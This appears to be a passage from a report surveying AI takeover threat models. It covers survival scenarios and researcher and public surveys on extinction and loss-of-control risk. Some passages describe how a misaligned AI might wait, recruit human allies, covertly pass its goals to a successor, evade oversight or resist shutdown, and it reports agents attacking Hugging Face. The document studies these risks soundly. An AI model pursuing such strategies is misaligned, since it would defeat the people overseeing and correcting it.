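People who fear a takeover usually reply that the machine could wait. *AI 2027* assumes this, and it answers nearly every objection about robots and power stations. But waiting is risky for the machine, because a company may retrain or replace its model within months, and the next one may have different goals. A misaligned system would do well to be patient if its future were secure, but if it expected its makers to switch it off soon, it might have to act too early or give up. It might also try to pass its goals on to its successor, as the system in *AI 2027* does, but it would have to do so without anyone noticing.

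A machine could also get people to act for it. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers, and tens of thousands of local allies helped him defeat the Aztec empire. Most had their own reasons to fight, and probably few expected Spain to rule them afterwards. An AI system with money and useful advice to offer could likewise find people willing to help it against their rivals. Disease also helped Cortés a great deal, so his small army was less decisive than the story suggests.

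The shortage of robots seems the obstacle most likely to disappear. Carmakers already build around 90 million vehicles a year, so industry could produce robots in enormous numbers once the designs worked and customers wanted them. But converting factories takes years, and the robots would have to be good enough to maintain the whole supply chain, including the mines. *AI 2027* allows only a few years for this, which seems much too fast unless AI speeds up engineering dramatically.

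Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report came out before the attack on Hugging Face, which showed progress in gaining access to systems but not in operating something like a power station.

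### How humanity might survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could avoid destruction over the next few thousand years. They say humanity fails to survive if it dies out, if its numbers fall drastically for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. By this definition, humanity would survive a takeover in which machines governed the world but left people mostly free.

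They describe four ways to survive, each with its own difficulty:

- *Technical plateau*: scientists never manage to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. Large investment and steady progress make this doubtful, and millions of human-level systems might be dangerous even without superintelligence.
- *Cultural plateau*: the world bans such AI. Every developer would have to stop, although each could gain by continuing.
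- *Alignment*: powerful systems have no wish to destroy people. They don't have to be kind, since indifference would be enough, but they might still compete with people for resources or resist control.
- *Oversight*: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Every safeguard can fail, and AI may sometimes become dangerous faster than safety methods improve.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of failure, each time assuming that the earlier protections have already failed. They work this out for several imaginary people:

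| Estimator | Technical plateau succeeds | Ban succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

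They think the strong optimist's figures are unreasonable and that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who sees an 80% chance of at least one of the two plateaus must still be 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk down to 5%. The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly gives this as the ratio between their estimates of the chance of survival, which are about 34% and 99.99% and so differ only by a factor of about three.

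The method has the same weakness that Yudkowsky found in Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues accept that there may be other ways to survive, and adding a fifth protection with a 50% chance of success would halve every figure in the last column. The method is still useful for making optimists say which protection they are counting on.

These figures cover a much longer period than Carlsmith's estimate, which runs only to 2070, so the two are not comparable. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over a decade but 63% over a thousand years. Someone could therefore believe the risk is high over millennia and still think this century fairly safe.

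Cappelen and colleagues think that accidents may be the most likely cause of a ban. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the age of passenger airships, though more than a million road deaths a year have not led to a ban on cars. In one of their examples, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city, so nobody is alarmed, and a stronger system destroys humanity ten years later. Christiano similarly worries that if people fix every small failure, they may never get a medium-sized warning. It would be wrong to let a disaster happen as a warning, and Cappelen and colleagues don't propose it. They suggest that researchers also plan how to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban.

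None of the four protections is quite the same as winning a war against machines. Cappelen and colleagues say misaligned systems might keep one another in check, or might fail each time they attack, but they doubt such luck would last. In a reply to critics, they say it isn't clear that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. That seems right for machines that no longer need us, but a system that still relies on human repair crews is easier to deter, because the crews can refuse to work.

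## Which threat models researchers take seriously

In surveys, most AI researchers give some weight to a permanent loss of human control, but when shown a list of particular dangers, they tend to worry more about what people will do with AI. Official reports and AI companies' safety rules are secondary evidence, because they show which dangers governments and companies monitor.

Surveys can correct false impressions, such as that all experts expect extinction or that none do. They can't be used to predict whether a takeover will happen, since nobody has a record of forecasting such events. Most also cover catastrophe in general, so a high figure rarely shows which threat model people had in mind.

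### Specialists compare scenarios

An early attempt to separate the threat models is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked them to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category:

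- a single superintelligent system takes control, as in Bostrom's book;
- many systems learn to seek influence and then fail people all at once, as in the second part of Christiano's essay;
- systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, as in the first part;
- people fight a war that AI causes or makes worse;
- people deliberately misuse AI outside such a war.

The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Even specialists did not single out the sudden takeover that dominated public discussion as the most likely scenario, and 69% of them said they had come to think it less likely since entering the field. They considered a war between humans a separate danger, and about as likely.

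The median total for the first three scenarios, in which machines pursue the wrong goals, was 50%. The medians for the separate scenarios were at most 12.5% each, so they add up to no more than 37.5%, but the median of a total can differ from the sum of the medians. If three people each put 100% on a different scenario, the median for every scenario is zero, while the median total is 100%.

In the 2020 survey, every scenario was given a probability of 70% or more by at least one researcher, while 89% of researchers gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

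The figures don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, because respondents were told to assume that one had occurred. The definition of catastrophe was also broad enough to include a nuclear war that better AI would have prevented. The survey took place two years before ChatGPT was released, and most respondents had chosen to work on AI risk.

In *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), safety researchers at DeepMind sorted the published arguments by technical cause and by route to disaster. The cause could be specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation or both, and the route could be a power-seeking system or harmful interactions among many systems. They put Carlsmith's report, Cotra's story of Alex, Ngo's paper and the second part of Christiano's essay in the same group, in which both causes lead to power-seeking.

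So did a previously unpublished argument by Rohin Shah, a member of the team. Shah compares training to a simple search in which a computer makes a random change to a program, keeps the change if the program scores better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. He argues that on difficult tasks the search should favour programs that choose plans by predicting their results, because these score well. The team said a key uncertainty was how closely a real trained system would resemble an ideal planner.

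In a companion post, the team agreed that a catastrophe from misaligned AI would most likely come from this group. Developers would scale up existing methods and train a system on human feedback, and the system would acquire unintended goals and hide them.

The reviewers also saw weaknesses in the arguments they favoured. They thought Carlsmith had said too little about how people would come to build such systems, and they noted limited evidence of machine learning systems seeking power. They asked why governments would not simply require humans to make military decisions, which might give people a physical defence against hostile robots. The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened the point about evidence, and the Pentagon's plans for more autonomy have weakened the one about regulation. The review remains a good guide to what one leading company's safety team believed in 2022, but the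 reviewers were few and already working on the problem.

### What thousands of AI researchers fear

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys a much broader group, people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading AI journals. In October 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 of them and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025.

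The team asked about half the respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For each scenario, more than 30% said it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, but far more of them chose those ratings for scenarios involving human misuse than for those in which AI has the wrong goals.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and found that the order of concern had hardly changed. It published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that 10% of the 19,874 people invited responded, and that the project analysed 1,580 answers after removing people it had invited by mistake.

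| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern, 2023 | Same, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes false information easy to spread | 86% | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |
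| A powerful AI with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe, or reduces people's role in decisions (two questions) | More than 30% | 43–46% |

People may find a danger concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and Grace and colleagues say their results can't distinguish between these reasons. False information probably ranks first because people already see it every day. Still, a third or more of ordinary AI researchers is a large share to be concerned about an idea as strange as a machine with the wrong goals.

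Another question in 2023 was more relevant to the central argument for takeover. The team listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each one in 2043. The median answer was below 50% for only one trait, "Take actions to attain power". The question required only *some* systems to behave this way, and OpenAI's agents arguably did in July 2026, so the typical researcher may have been too sceptical.

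The same researchers expressed both concern and skepticism. After reading a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced machine gives people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Someone can hold both opinions by thinking that Russell has found a real difficulty but that most of the public is worried about something else.

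### What the 10% figure means

The best-known figure in these surveys is the median estimate of how likely advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

The median doubled in fourteen months because of a fairly small change in opinion. Many people answer in round numbers, such as exactly 5% or exactly 10%. Across the three versions of the question in 2023, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 51% did, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean in 2024 was much higher than the median, at about 18%, because 26% of respondents gave a probability of 25% or more.

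People also tend to shorten the question when they repeat the answer. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the median view at roughly a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all". But the question also covers a future in which everyone survives but nobody has any say in what happens, and some respondents may have been thinking mainly of that. Nor does it specify who is in control, so a permanent dictatorship that used AI to rule the world could qualify, as could a war that ended civilisation. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of AI takeover.

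Its wording has a measurable effect. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions:

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Future advances in AI, within the next hundred years | 5% | 41% |

The first two rows can't both be right, because a catastrophe in which people fail to control AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI and can't be more likely than all the kinds together. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to picture. AI Impacts used the same wording in both years, so the wording doesn't explain the rise between them, but the inconsistency shows that a difference between 5% and 10% may mean very little.

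Forecasts of human-level AI are even more sensitive to wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not give them the same chance for every *occupation* until 2098.

### Critics of the surveys and the replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complained that many of the 2023 survey's questions came from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. He pointed out that some required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than people at everything. Tim van Erven, who studies machine learning at the University of Amsterdam, objected to asking about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

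Others suspected that worried researchers had been keener to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Grace replies mainly to this last group:

- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also paid people to take part, so that those with no strong feelings would have a reason to.
- Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have left in protest at the questions on extinction.
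- Only about 10% of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs.
- Respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else.
- Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates, so their absence would have made the result too low.

This is a good answer to the charge that activists swamped the survey, and a partial answer to Dietterich. Respondents had to assume in one question that high-level machine intelligence would exist, but not in the three versions in the table, which produced similar figures.

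The replies are weaker against van Erven. If people who have barely considered the subject give the same number as people who have thought about it more, the number may reflect how people respond to a question about an unfamiliar disaster. Many of them may use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Grace accepts that the answers are rough guesses, not reliable forecasts. She argues that they are still useful because they refute the common claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction.

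Researchers give a very different impression when they answer in their own words. Karanam's team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, and she concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they are mostly not concerned about it. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question, evidently in the same survey.

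Grace criticises that survey in turn, because only 4% of the people invited took part and the team left out a fifth of the completed answers. But the two results don't conflict. AI Impacts found that most researchers can't dismiss the possibility of catastrophe, while the London team found that it is rarely their main concern. In the same way, a woman who thinks her house has a 5% chance of flooding may still say that her job is what worries her.

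### Concentrated power and weapons

Panels that compare many dangers at once also put human decisions near the top. The 272 experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues looked five years ahead, to late 2030. They worked in three rounds, and between rounds they read one another's anonymous reasons and could change their ratings. On the assumption that governments and companies take no new precautions, they judged these to be the most severe:

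- AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, hacking or copying itself;
- competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems;
- the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks;
- the centralisation of power;
- false information.

Experts gave the first category a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the second 16.6%. The first deliberately covers any harm from dangerous capabilities, whether the cause is a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident, so its high rank isn't evidence for one threat model over another.

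"Catastrophe" also has a weaker meaning here than in the rest of this debate. It covers more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of over $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. The ranking is therefore more informative than the percentages. Even assuming that people would adopt practical safeguards, the experts gave five dangers more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, including weapons and centralised power, as well as inequality and unemployment.

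For extinction alone, Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which specialists put the chance from AI this century at roughly 3%. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting ordinary events, put it at about 0.4%. They knew less about AI than the specialists but more about forecasting, and nobody knows which matters more for an unprecedented event.

People who lead work on AI safety are much more pessimistic. In February 2026, 59 of the attendees at a private summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Asked how their community should change its priorities, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort against people who might use AI to seize power. On average, respondents wanted slightly less effort against takeover by misaligned AI,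 though those who expected human-level AI by 2032 tended to want more.

They were asked where extra effort would do the most good, and far more people already work on misalignment, so their answers don't show that they think a coup is more likely than a rebellion. One critic added that the organisers had invited people who broadly shared an outlook, circulated memos that argued for this priority, and then polled them. The organisers replied that many attendees had held these views beforehand and may not have read the memos before answering. Selection is still a serious problem for the 25% figure, because people who think the danger is tiny seldom make a career of studying it.

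The same caution applies to individuals who speak out. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Both know the technology well, but neither was picked at random. In the L.A. Times article, David Krueger, who runs a non-profit on large-scale AI risks, emphasises a different route. He says people are themselves handing more and more power to AI, including decisions about whom to kill in war.

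### Opinion after the summer of 2026

All the large surveys of researchers took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a smaller survey that the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Of 103 researchers, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. But most thought the major risks lay in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, and nearly half expected its long-run effect on humanity to be good.

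Almost four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of a group of researchers favoured slowing or stopping it. Both figures probably come from the same survey, with the second also including those who would stop development.

The difference between the Cybernews and AI Impacts surveys is not good evidence that the attack changed researchers' minds, because the two teams asked different questions of different people. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, only 34% preferred slower progress, and just as many preferred faster. Cybernews had 103 respondents, so its margin of error would be about ten percentage points even if it had chosen them at random.

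The American public seems more frightened than the researchers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The typical researcher puts the chance at 10%, which would hardly count as "likely". But the comparison is loose, because people attach very different numbers to "somewhat likely" and can choose that answer without giving the question further thought.

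A year later, about eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC pollsters that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about as many said the same about protecting workers. Many people who want human control may therefore be thinking of their jobs as much as of an AI takeover.

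National security professionals are closer to the important decisions about military AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, draws on a survey in which a majority of them put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Campaigners at the Future of Life Institute supported the survey, but its result is still notable because former officials and retired officers seem unlikely to get their fears from science fiction.

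### What official reports and companies track

The dangers that governments and companies choose to monitor are another kind of evidence about which threats are taken seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control is listed under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. The effects on society include those on jobs and people's autonomy, which overlap with quiet displacement. No main heading covers coups or machines in command of weapons.

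If the report covers a danger, there is enough research on it for experts to summarise, but governments may not believe in it. According to its disclaimer, the report need not represent the views of its chair, its writers or the governments that supported it.

AI companies make a stronger commitment in their safety frameworks, which name the abilities that should trigger extra precautions. The 2025 versions had much in common. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and put AI that copies itself or undermines safeguards on a secondary list for further study. Anthropic set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for AI that can automate AI research. Google DeepMind covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated research, and had begun to address systems that might work out how to evade human control.

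The companies took misuse most seriously and treated takeover by a misaligned system as a danger that needed more research. They paid special attention to automated AI research, which is relevant to both dangers because it could lead to an intelligence explosion whether people or a misaligned system were in charge.

The absence of other fears from these frameworks is weaker evidence. The frameworks rely on tests of what a single model can do, and no such test would reveal that an economy was gradually ceasing to need people. None of the three companies set a threshold for a model's ability to help someone seize a state, either. This may be because the danger is hard to measure, but Davidson and colleagues consider an executive at a leading AI company the most likely culprit, and executives have a say in what these frameworks include.

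### Support for each of the five fears

The groups answered different questions, so their figures can't be used to rank the five fears by likelihood, but they do show where each fear has serious support. The classic robot revolt has the least support. None of these surveys included a question about machines that resent their makers, although some researchers expect hostile robots to appear late in other scenarios.

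| Form of the fear | Signs of support | Among whom | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet displacement | Christiano's version had a median share of 10–12.5% of AI catastrophes in 2020; inequality and unemployment remain a leading danger even with safeguards | Safety specialists; the expert panel of Saeri and colleagues | Mass unemployment is not in itself a loss of control |
| Robot revolt | No direct support; robots matter only as tools in other scenarios | Films and fiction, mainly | Nobody has asked researchers about it directly |
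| Machines in command of weapons | War had a median share of 10–12.5% in 2020; weapons and cyberattacks are among the five most severe dangers | Safety specialists; the same expert panel; individual researchers such as Krueger | Most questions concern people who use AI weapons, not machines that give orders |
| Power as a means to a goal | The three scenarios with misaligned AI had a median total of 50% in 2020; 43–46% of AI researchers were seriously concerned about AI with the wrong goals in 2024 | Most safety specialists; a large minority of AI researchers; the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as loss of control | Only 3% of researchers name existential risk as their main concern |
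| People seize power with machines | About 70% of AI researchers were seriously concerned about authoritarian control in 2024; centralised power is among the five most severe dangers; 43 of 59 safety leaders want more work on it | AI researchers in general; the expert panel; safety leaders | A ruler who uses AI to stay in power is not the same as a coup by machine army |
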